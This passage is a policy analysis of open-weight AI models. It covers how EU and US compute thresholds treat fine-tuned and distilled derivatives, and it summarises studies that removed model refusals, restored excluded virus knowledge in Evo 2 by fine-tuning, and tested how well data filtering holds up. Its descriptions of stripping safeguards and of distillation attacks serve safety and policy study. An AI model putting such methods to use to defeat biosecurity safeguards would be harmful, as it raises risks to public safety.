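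A footnote to METR's review describes the most important gap for the law on derivatives. OpenAI's threat model assumed an attacker with limited resources, and METR was not asked to consider what someone with more could do. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the weights for others to build on. The threat model did not cover this case, even though it is an obvious way for a specialized hazardous model to arise without bad intent.

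### A similar test in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test before releasing its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company reports that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

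The company describes a narrower experiment than OpenAI's. It removed the refusals but does not mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, which was the second half of OpenAI's method. Its results therefore show what an attacker would get from Inkling with the safeguards gone, but are weaker evidence of how much capability a determined specialist developer could add.

It also disclosed much less, publishing its conclusions on the fine-tuned versions without scores. Readers therefore cannot see how close those versions came to any limit, or which models they came close to. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and none found that it would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. One of them, FAR.AI,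 looked for dangerous capabilities in the same fields as the fine-tuning study.

Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines compared its model with models that people could already download. It accepts that a finding from such a comparison is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling was easier to customise or use for harm. It has promised a more detailed framework that would cover, among other things, when to stop a release.

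Nobody has set a common standard for tests of this kind. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that developers alone decide whether to release open weights. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, says that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and need not publish the results.

### How much compute the models took

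OpenAI has not published a figure in FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI does state that the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, the total is:

2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 40% figure is an assumption. At 20% the total would be 1.5 × 10^24, and at 50% it would be 3.8 × 10^24. Even at full speed throughout, the chips would have reached only 7.6 × 10^24. To pass 10^25, OpenAI would have had to use a faster 8-bit format and still run the chips at about two thirds of that format's higher peak speed, which is unlikely.

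The other method, based on parameters and tokens, gives a lower estimate. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, and only those count in the 6 × P × D formula. OpenAI says only that it trained the model on "trillions of tokens". If it used 15 trillion, as Meta did for Llama 3, the total is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10^24 would take nearly 100 trillion tokens. Models that use only some of their parameters at a time often use chips inefficiently, so 3 × 10^24 is probably too high.

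A modifier would become a provider under the EU's one-third test after using about 10^24 FLOP by the higher estimate, or about 1.5 × 10^23 by the lower one. The sixfold difference is far outside the 30% accuracy the Commission expects, so a cautious modifier would use the lower figure.

Thinking Machines disclosed more about Inkling. It uses 41 billion parameters for each token, according to the model card, and Thinking Machines says it pre-trained the model on 45 trillion tokens:

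6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU systemic-risk threshold (10^25) | US state thresholds (10^26) | One third of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 or less | Below | Below | 10^24 or less |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | Just above | Below | 3.7 × 10^24 |

### Which laws would have required the test

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess what others could make from them, and gpt-oss-120b's training run used too little compute for the Act to presume systemic risk. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed, but the presumption would apply only if that compute were more than twice what the training run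 used. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, but OpenAI's own results would make it hard to show that gpt-oss-120b matches the most advanced models.

California, New York and Illinois had no such law in force in August 2025. gpt-oss-120b would not be a frontier model under their later laws either, because its estimated compute is less than a thirtieth of their threshold.

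Inkling, by contrast, exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold by about 10% on the estimate above, so the EU would presume that it has systemic risk. If the estimate is right, Thinking Machines had to assess foreseeable modifications before offering Inkling in the EU, and its fine-tuning study would count towards that legal duty. But the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 10%. Thinking Machines could also try to rebut the presumption by showing that Inkling is well behind the most capable models, as its own benchmark table suggests.

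The main legal difference is who gets to see the developer's reasoning. METR asked OpenAI to explain where it sets the threshold for High capability and did not get a full answer. The AI Office could require a full answer for a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

An attacker like the one OpenAI imagined could become a provider under the EU's rule for modifiers, unlike Cisco, if they spent a seven-figure budget on fine-tuning and published the result. At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, $1 million buys about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of even the higher estimate of gpt-oss-120b's training compute. However, the Commission's narrower way of counting compute for smaller models might exclude much of this work.

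METR's biology start-up is the more troubling case. Suppose it spent about $70,000 retraining gpt-oss-120b with 10^23 FLOP, then published the weights. The retraining would use less than one third of the original model's training compute on either estimate. Neither the start-up nor OpenAI would have to test the new model under the EU's general-purpose rules, and OpenAI's voluntary test did not cover it.

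## Biology models trained without dangerous data: Evo 2 and Deep Ignorance

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control what others train it to do, but it can leave hazardous material out of the original training data. Researchers have tested how far this limits what derivatives can do, using two open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters each. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect humans. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that a little fine-tuning restored some of the missing ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a language model's training data. The resulting model withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training, but it could still use the missing information when someone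 included it in the prompt.

Neither base model meets the European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, because Evo 2 generates DNA instead of language and training the Deep Ignorance model took too little compute. The one-third test therefore doesn't normally apply to models derived from them.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing viruses

Evo 2 learns to predict which of DNA's four chemical letters comes next in a genome, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. It can then estimate the effect of a mutation or generate new sequences. The developers' paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026), describes training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life.

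Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) from its training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. This weakened the published model. According to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, prompts for human-infecting viruses produced only random DNA.

Black and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful human-infecting viruses. They fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria, to check whether extra training on any virus would have the same effect. The team withheld its code and some details of its methods because they could be misused.

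The team first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. Lower is better, and random guessing among DNA's four letters gives 4. On 12 human-infecting viruses held out of fine-tuning, the median was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the version trained on human-infecting viruses. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The version trained on human-infecting viruses scored 2.16 on the genomes in its training data, so most of what it learned was specific to those viruses.

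The second test was closer to real misuse. The models had to predict which mutations help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies, although none had trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original and the control did no better than guessing. The version trained on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for this task scored 0.8.

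The recovery is partial, and someone who wanted only these predictions would do better with the existing tool. Black and colleagues reply that a single fine-tuned genome model might help with many other tasks that they did not test. Their results may also understate what is possible, because limited computing power forced them to use a version of Evo 2 that reads much shorter stretches of DNA. But that change may have slightly damaged the original model, so some of the improvement may have come from repairing the damage.

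These tests covered prediction but not the design of new genomes, which is their biggest gap. Someone misusing a model can tolerate many failures, so a model that usually generates nonsense but occasionally produces a viable virus could be more worrying than its average score suggests. Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026) reports that researchers have used genome models to design working viruses that infect bacteria, all closely related to an existing virus. Evo 2's developers had kept that kind of virus in its training data. It remains unknown whether fine-tuning could produce the same ability for the excluded viruses.

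### A second test of Evo 2

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of Evo 2 and found that recovery depended heavily on how closely the viruses were related. Fine-tuning on some species for less than one hour on a single chip made the model about as good at predicting a close relative's genome as at predicting harmless DNA from its original training. In two tests on more distant relatives, much longer training lowered perplexity by about a fifth in one and had no significant effect in the other.

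Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. After about 29 chip-hours, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. That is close to the score of a protein model whose developers did not exclude these viruses, but it is low in absolute terms. They say their findings do not show that Evo 2 is currently a real-world threat.

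The researchers also tested Evo 2 without fine-tuning it, using the model's internal activity instead of its output to make predictions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with the effects of mutations and up to 0.46 with the virulence of influenza strains in mice. They conclude that Evo 2 probably learned something about dangerous viruses despite their exclusion from its training data.

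More than half of Evo 2's virulence score may have nothing to do with what it learned about genomes. Wei and colleagues ran the same analysis on an ordinary Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA, and report that Evo 2 scored 77% higher, which implies that Llama scored about 0.26. Evo 2's remaining advantage is still evidence that a model can infer something about a category of data that was removed from its training.

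### Deep Ignorance

Deep Ignorance, a paper mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a filter flagged documents containing certain biological terms. Some versions of the filter removed every flagged document, while others used a small classifier to keep harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the training compute.

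O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats. They excluded questions that models could answer by guesswork. On the original test, three other models had all answered 32% of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the improved tests. Random guessing would score about 25% on the two biological tests.

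| Model | Threat-related questions, options shown together | Threat-related questions, each option rated separately | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Stricter filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Lighter filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering removed much of the models' advantage over guessing and hardly affected their general knowledge. But even the unfiltered model was weak, so there was little dangerous knowledge to remove. The team stopped training once that model passed 50% on the original test, and it was not competitive with other open models of its size.

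The team then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The text included papers that experts had used to write the test questions, which should have made the attack more effective. The filtered models still withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

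Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. When the team trained the models further on unrelated text, the safeguards added after the original training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not rise. Businesses that adapt open models could therefore remove an added safeguard without intending to or noticing.

Filtering was much less effective in an "open-book" test, where the team gave the models a passage containing the answer to each question. The filtered models did well on this test. A method that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous topics blocked these answers and worked well alongside filtering. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an open-book attack together.

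An open-book test partly measures reading comprehension, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without the model. The result is more worrying if the model can combine several sources or explain a difficult text to a novice, but the test did not measure either ability.

### Why the results differ

The two models are nearly the same size, and the amount of computing was similar. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 34 chip-hours, and the longest of Wei and colleagues' tests of mutation effects took 29. Other differences are more likely to explain the results.

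Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. But viruses depend on the cells they infect and share much of their genetic machinery, so a model trained on the genomes of animals and bacteria still learns a good deal that applies to viruses. The threat-related questions in Deep Ignorance depend more often on particular facts than on such general patterns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and that it seems much less reliable at suppressing general tendencies, such as writing abusive text.

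The two cases also differ in how easy it is to get the data needed to reverse the exclusion. The genomes missing from Evo 2 were public and already in the form the model uses. Good text about biological threats is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that the proxy questions and documents they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain. They consider data a more serious obstacle than computing, since anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could cheaply run thousands.

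The two sets of studies also judged success differently. Black and colleagues looked for any sign that the ability was returning, and counted a score of 0.59 as evidence that exclusion can fail. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering lasted longer than other safeguards, and by that standard Evo 2's exclusion might have looked fairly strong too. They could also compare their filtered model with an otherwise similar unfiltered one. Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is hard to say what share of the missing ability came back.

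### Later work

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering in models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others, and the effect was greater in larger models. This encouraging result suggests that the initial effect of filtering does not weaken as models grow, at least within this range, but it does not show that the effect would survive fine-tuning.

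Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge, their test case, while training a language model. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data with suppression as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, training models on deliberately false biology, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Suppression looks more promising, but the model was small and medical text is only a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

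Attackers' tools are improving as well. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biology models. It concludes that excluding data slows or deters attackers but does not block them. Fine-tuning a genome model currently takes specialist skill, but an attacker who can delegate the programming to a language model needs less of it.

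Outsiders may also have data that the original developer never saw. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that proprietary or state-controlled datasets make a model's potential capabilities hard to judge. A laboratory with its own measurements of dangerous viruses could use them to produce a derivative much more capable than any that Black's or Wei's team made from public data.

### How EU law would treat the derivatives

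The larger version of Evo 2 took a substantial amount of compute. The developers' preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, gives it 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of training data. Treating each letter as a token, the usual approximation gives:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger version of Evo 2 was trained with about 22 times the compute in the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. Both versions fall outside the Commission's criterion, however, because they generate DNA rather than language, images or video.

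The law firm Freshfields notes that a model that misses the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it displays substantial generality and competence across a broad range of tasks. The case for Evo 2 qualifying this way seems weak, since all its tasks concern genetic sequences, even though it handles every domain of life and can both predict and generate. The Commission's examples of narrow models include one that forecasts the weather, which isn't general in the Act's sense even though it covers the whole planet.

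If Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model, the one-third test does not apply. A third of the larger version's compute is about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $520,000 at the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed. A company could spend twice that retraining Evo 2 on the genomes of dangerous viruses and publish the weights without becoming a provider under these rules. The Commission also could not designate the result as a model with systemic risk unless it was itself general-purpose.

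If someone joined a genome model to a language model so that users could ask for sequences in ordinary English, the combined model could count as general-purpose because of its language abilities. The Commission would then have to decide which model was the base for the one-third test, and its guidelines have no clear rule for this.

The Deep Ignorance model does generate language, so its status depends mainly on its own training compute. O'Brien and colleagues put this at 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third of the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission could make an exception, but it would be unlikely to do so for a model that answered only 45% of questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%.

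A larger language model could easily be general-purpose, and the same filtering would not change its classification. But the one-third test would still miss almost anyone who tried to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 0.055% as many tokens as the original training, so an attack would need about 600 times as many tokens as theirs to reach one third. Even if a stronger method let a model withstand 20 times as much fine-tuning, that would be only 1.1%. Supplying the information with the question, or analysing a model's internal activity as Wei and colleagues did, requires no modification.

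If the larger model had systemic risk, its provider could cite filtering in the case it makes under the Code of Practice for releasing the weights. The provider should then also test the model with the filtered-out information supplied, because many people use language models with search tools. The general-purpose rules do not require such a case for a model like Evo 2. Evo 2's developers excluded the viruses voluntarily, and another developer could include them and publish the weights without breaking those rules.

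The larger version of Evo 2 would also have exceeded the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order by a factor of about 22, but President Trump revoked the order a month before the preprint appeared.

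## Distilled models: DeepSeek-R1 and its students

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models trained on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them written by a version of R1. It built these students from open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student took an estimated 0.02% of the compute used to train its base model. The student scored 73% on a mathematics competition, compared with 27% for Alibaba's own chat version of the base model.

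EU rules count the compute used to train the weights a student model started from, but not the compute used to train its teacher. A student of a very large closed model can therefore be treated as a small model. This has become a bigger issue since 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale.

### How DeepSeek made the students reason

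*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the team used reinforcement learning to train V3-Base, DeepSeek's general model, to reason at length before answering. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to V3-Base and trained it on thousands of samples of R1-Zero's reasoning, filtered and rewritten to be readable. They then added several more stages of training.

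One of those stages produced the students' training data. An intermediate version of R1 answered each problem several times, and the team kept only the correct, readable answers, which left about 600,000 samples. Another 200,000, on subjects such as writing and translation, came largely from V3's training data. The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the samples were about mathematics or programming.

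DeepSeek then trained the Qwen and Llama models on this set by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The table gives percentage scores compiled in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) for the 32-billion-parameter student and for the paper's own model, s1-32B, which also started from Qwen.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
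| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

On AIME, the student closed 86% of the gap between the Qwen chat model and R1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it closed only 58%. This difference is consistent with distillation passing on a way of working more easily than knowledge, but the training set also contained little science, which could also explain it.

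Newer open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, score higher than all of these on GPQA Diamond. Anyone repeating DeepSeek's method today would have a better teacher and a better base model.

The usual approximation gives the compute for one pass through the samples:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Alibaba says it trained the Qwen2.5 family on 18 trillion tokens, so training the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The compute fraction is therefore 0.024%, or about 0.07% if DeepSeek trained on the samples three times. The fraction is similar for a student based on Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

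R1 itself needed much more compute. DeepSeek reports 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which are about as fast as the H100, including the work on R1-Zero. At 40% of peak speed, the total is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 6% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the formula gives for V3-Base. Even at peak speed it would be 16%, well below the 25% derived earlier from Erben and colleagues' figures. The lower estimate depends on DeepSeek's own accounts, but R1 stayed far below the EU's systemic-risk threshold under either estimate.

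### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Muennighoff's team wanted to find the simplest way to train a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning and answer to each. They then selected 1,000, favouring hard questions from a wide range of subjects. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the selected answers were correct. They accepted the errors because they wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning.

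Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. If the chips again achieved 40% of their peak speed, the compute was:

16 × 26 × 60 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

That is about 0.0003% of the base model's compute. The team would have needed over 100,000 times as much to reach the one-third threshold. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own training, the run would cost $14. This excludes the cost of generating 59,000 answers and running the models that graded and filtered them.

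The results are less precise than they appear in the table, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Some of the improvement also came after training, when the researchers made the model reason for longer than it normally would. This raised its score from 50% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems. Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation used for this extra reasoning.

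The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the amount of training. In one comparison, the model scored 50% on AIME after training on the 1,000 selected examples and 36.7% after training on 1,000 picked at random. Training on all 59,000 examples took 56 times as many chip-hours as training on the selected 1,000 and produced a score of 53.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had already learned to reason during pre-training and that the examples only activated the ability. If so, a developer could not expect a thousand examples to work as well in a hazardous field whose basic facts the base model had not learned.

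The team later made a successor, s1.1, which replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). American academics had thus combined weights from Alibaba with behaviour from DeepSeek without needing either company to take part.

### What counts in the EU

The European Commission uses a cumulative measure of training compute to decide whether a model passes the systemic-risk threshold, and a narrower one for other models. They treat distillation differently:

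| Compute used to | Cumulative measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|
| Train the student on the samples | Counts | Counts |
| Train a base model whose weights the student inherits | Counts | Probably counts |
| Generate samples that are not public | Counts, even for discarded samples | Does not count |
| Generate samples that are public | Does not count | Does not count |
| Train the teacher | Does not count | Does not count |

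Inherited weights probably count under the narrower measure too, because the base model's training directly updated those parameters. However, the Commission mentions inherited weights only under the cumulative measure.

The Commission leaves out the generation of public samples because they may be indistinguishable from other public data. It gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training. A likely reason is that including it would put every student of a very large model above the systemic-risk threshold, even if the student was weak.

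Suppose a company trains a student from scratch. The student has 8 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the figures are:

Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Generating the samples: 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

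Generating the samples takes four times as much compute as training on them. Generation takes more compute than a single pass of training whenever the teacher uses over three times as many parameters per token as the student. If the samples stay private, the student's cumulative total is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Under the narrower measure, it is 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the 10^23 that indicates a general-purpose model. The student would then normally fall outside the general-purpose rules, even though its teacher was 50 times above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still make an exception for an unusually capable student.

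The one-third test has no obvious denominator here, because the company has not modified anyone's weights. The Commission's guidance on modifiers doesn't mention distillation. If the Commission treated the student as a modified version of its teacher, the denominator would be the teacher's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute fraction would be 0.02%.

When a student starts from an open model, the compute used to modify it is measured as a fraction of the open model's compute. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is a modified Qwen model, so DeepSeek would have become its provider only by using more than a third of Alibaba's 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. R1's compute is not part of the calculation. DeepSeek reports that creating the samples took 5,000 chip-hours, which is at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That may be nine times the compute used to train the student, but the narrower measure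 excludes it. The narrower measure applies because the Qwen model is below 10^25 FLOP. Including the compute for the samples would raise the fraction only to about 0.2%.

The Qwen base model, R1 and this student were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek would have to assess the student's systemic risk unless the Commission designated one of these models.

Excluding public samples creates an odd incentive to publish them. A developer whose cumulative total was slightly above 10^25 FLOP might get below that threshold by doing so. The s1 team published its samples, so the compute Gemini used to write them would not count under either measure. But publishing samples also lets other developers train students on them without paying for a teacher.

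### The 2026 dispute

In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using disguised forms of distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude to improve their* (2026). Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude models.

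The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) breaks the total down into more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. DeepSeek allegedly focused on reasoning, and the other two on coding and using software tools. All three are based in China, where Anthropic does not allow the use of its services.

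Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The Tech Portal adds that unnamed industry partners had seen similar activity. The evidence is detailed for such a dispute, but outsiders cannot check private account logs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI had not explained its own accusations in comparable detail. It also reports Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

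The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability a student gained. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of samples it used to train R1's students, but 150 times the number the s1 team needed. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax would total about 70 billion tokens if they were as long as DeepSeek's samples.

In September, Anthropic further accused Chinese companies of passing their own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Anthropic said this had exposed sensitive military and government data. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of another outlet's report, gives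 a figure of 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation. If correct, that would be over nine times the February total for all three companies.

The US government supported the accusations the same month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1.

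DeepSeek's earlier account of its training data conflicts with part of this. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. They also say that DeepSeek's own models wrote R1's reasoning samples. But their claim about web pages and e-books covers only pre-training, so it does not rule out that DeepSeek used American models' outputs later in V3's development.

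It is also unclear which laws the alleged conduct would break. Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and regional restrictions. The Hacker News calls such copying illegal, while Tom's Hardware says it violates US export controls. Breaking a supplier's terms does not in itself breach the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The joint advisory recommends ways to reduce the effects of distillation but imposes no new duties.

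If one of these students reached the EU market, its developer would have to count the compute used to generate private samples toward the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission doesn't say whether this applies when the samples were generated on another company's chips. The developer would also struggle to calculate this compute, because companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models. It would probably be small. If Claude used 500 billion parameters per token, which is purely an assumption, generating 70 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.7% of the threshold.

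### Whether safeguards pass to the student

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or attack computers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but there are good technical reasons to believe it.

A student model cannot learn safeguards such as filters and account bans, because they are not part of the teacher's outputs. It can learn to refuse requests, but only if its training data includes enough refusals. A developer who wants a capable student has little reason to collect them, and a set of mathematics and programming answers would contain hardly any.

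R1 received much of its safety training in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless answers as well as helpful ones. DeepSeek generated the samples used to train R1's students before that stage, and it did not use reinforcement learning on the students. The students may have kept some caution from the Qwen and Llama models they started from, but even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards.

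Guo and colleagues rate R1's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rate DeepSeek's online service as safer because a separate system checks the model's answers, but people who download R1 or its students do not get that system. They also warn that users can bypass R1's safeguards and that its reasoning ability could make dangerous plans more workable.

None of this measures how often R1's students refuse dangerous requests compared with R1 or their base models. Such a test would be simple to run and would be better evidence of the students' safety than any compute figure. It would not measure what the students had learned to do, though, and researchers reported in 2026 that a model can gain hazardous capabilities from training on the outputs of a safeguarded model.

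### Proposals to close the gap

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to make a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and when it was written, neither the AI Act nor President Biden's executive order specified how to treat distillation.

They consider distillation together with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a student learns from a teacher's demonstrations but may surpass it. One such student needed only about a tenth as many training steps to match a model trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" uses an earlier model to speed up the training of a new one. Studies found that it reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to match the earlier model, and by 2 to 5 when the aim was to surpass it.

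From these figures, Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the compute. They propose lowering the thresholds tenfold for models made this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. They expected regulators to cope because fewer than 40 organisations had developed a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024. But they concede that distillation is cheap and that the number of developers using it could grow considerably; a team of six made Orca, one of their examples.

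The tenfold saving is a rough upper estimate. Several of the distillation examples show only that a student was smaller than its teacher, not how much compute distillation saved. In one experiment that did compare compute, the best distilled models needed 60% less than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

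The lower threshold would also produce strange results in the EU, where inherited compute counts. R1's 32-billion-parameter student has a cumulative total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would be presumed to have systemic risk. The same would be true of s1-32B after a $14 training run, but not of the Qwen model that supplied nearly all of that compute. Any academic group could then cross the threshold in an afternoon, which undermines the estimate of 40 organisations.

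The other proposal would regulate every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This rule fits the example of the student trained from scratch much better, since that student's abilities came from a teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It would not cover R1's students, because R1 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. New York's legislature also adopted a clause on distillation but later dropped it.

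A rule based on the teacher model would need to set a minimum amount of training on the teacher's output. Without one, it might cover a model trained on 1,000 of a large model's answers, or even one trained on web pages that happened to contain some. Regulators would also need to find out which model was the teacher. A company that had used fraudulent accounts to reach a closed model would be unlikely to disclose it, so regulators would need evidence from the teacher's developer, such as the account records that Anthropic says it has.

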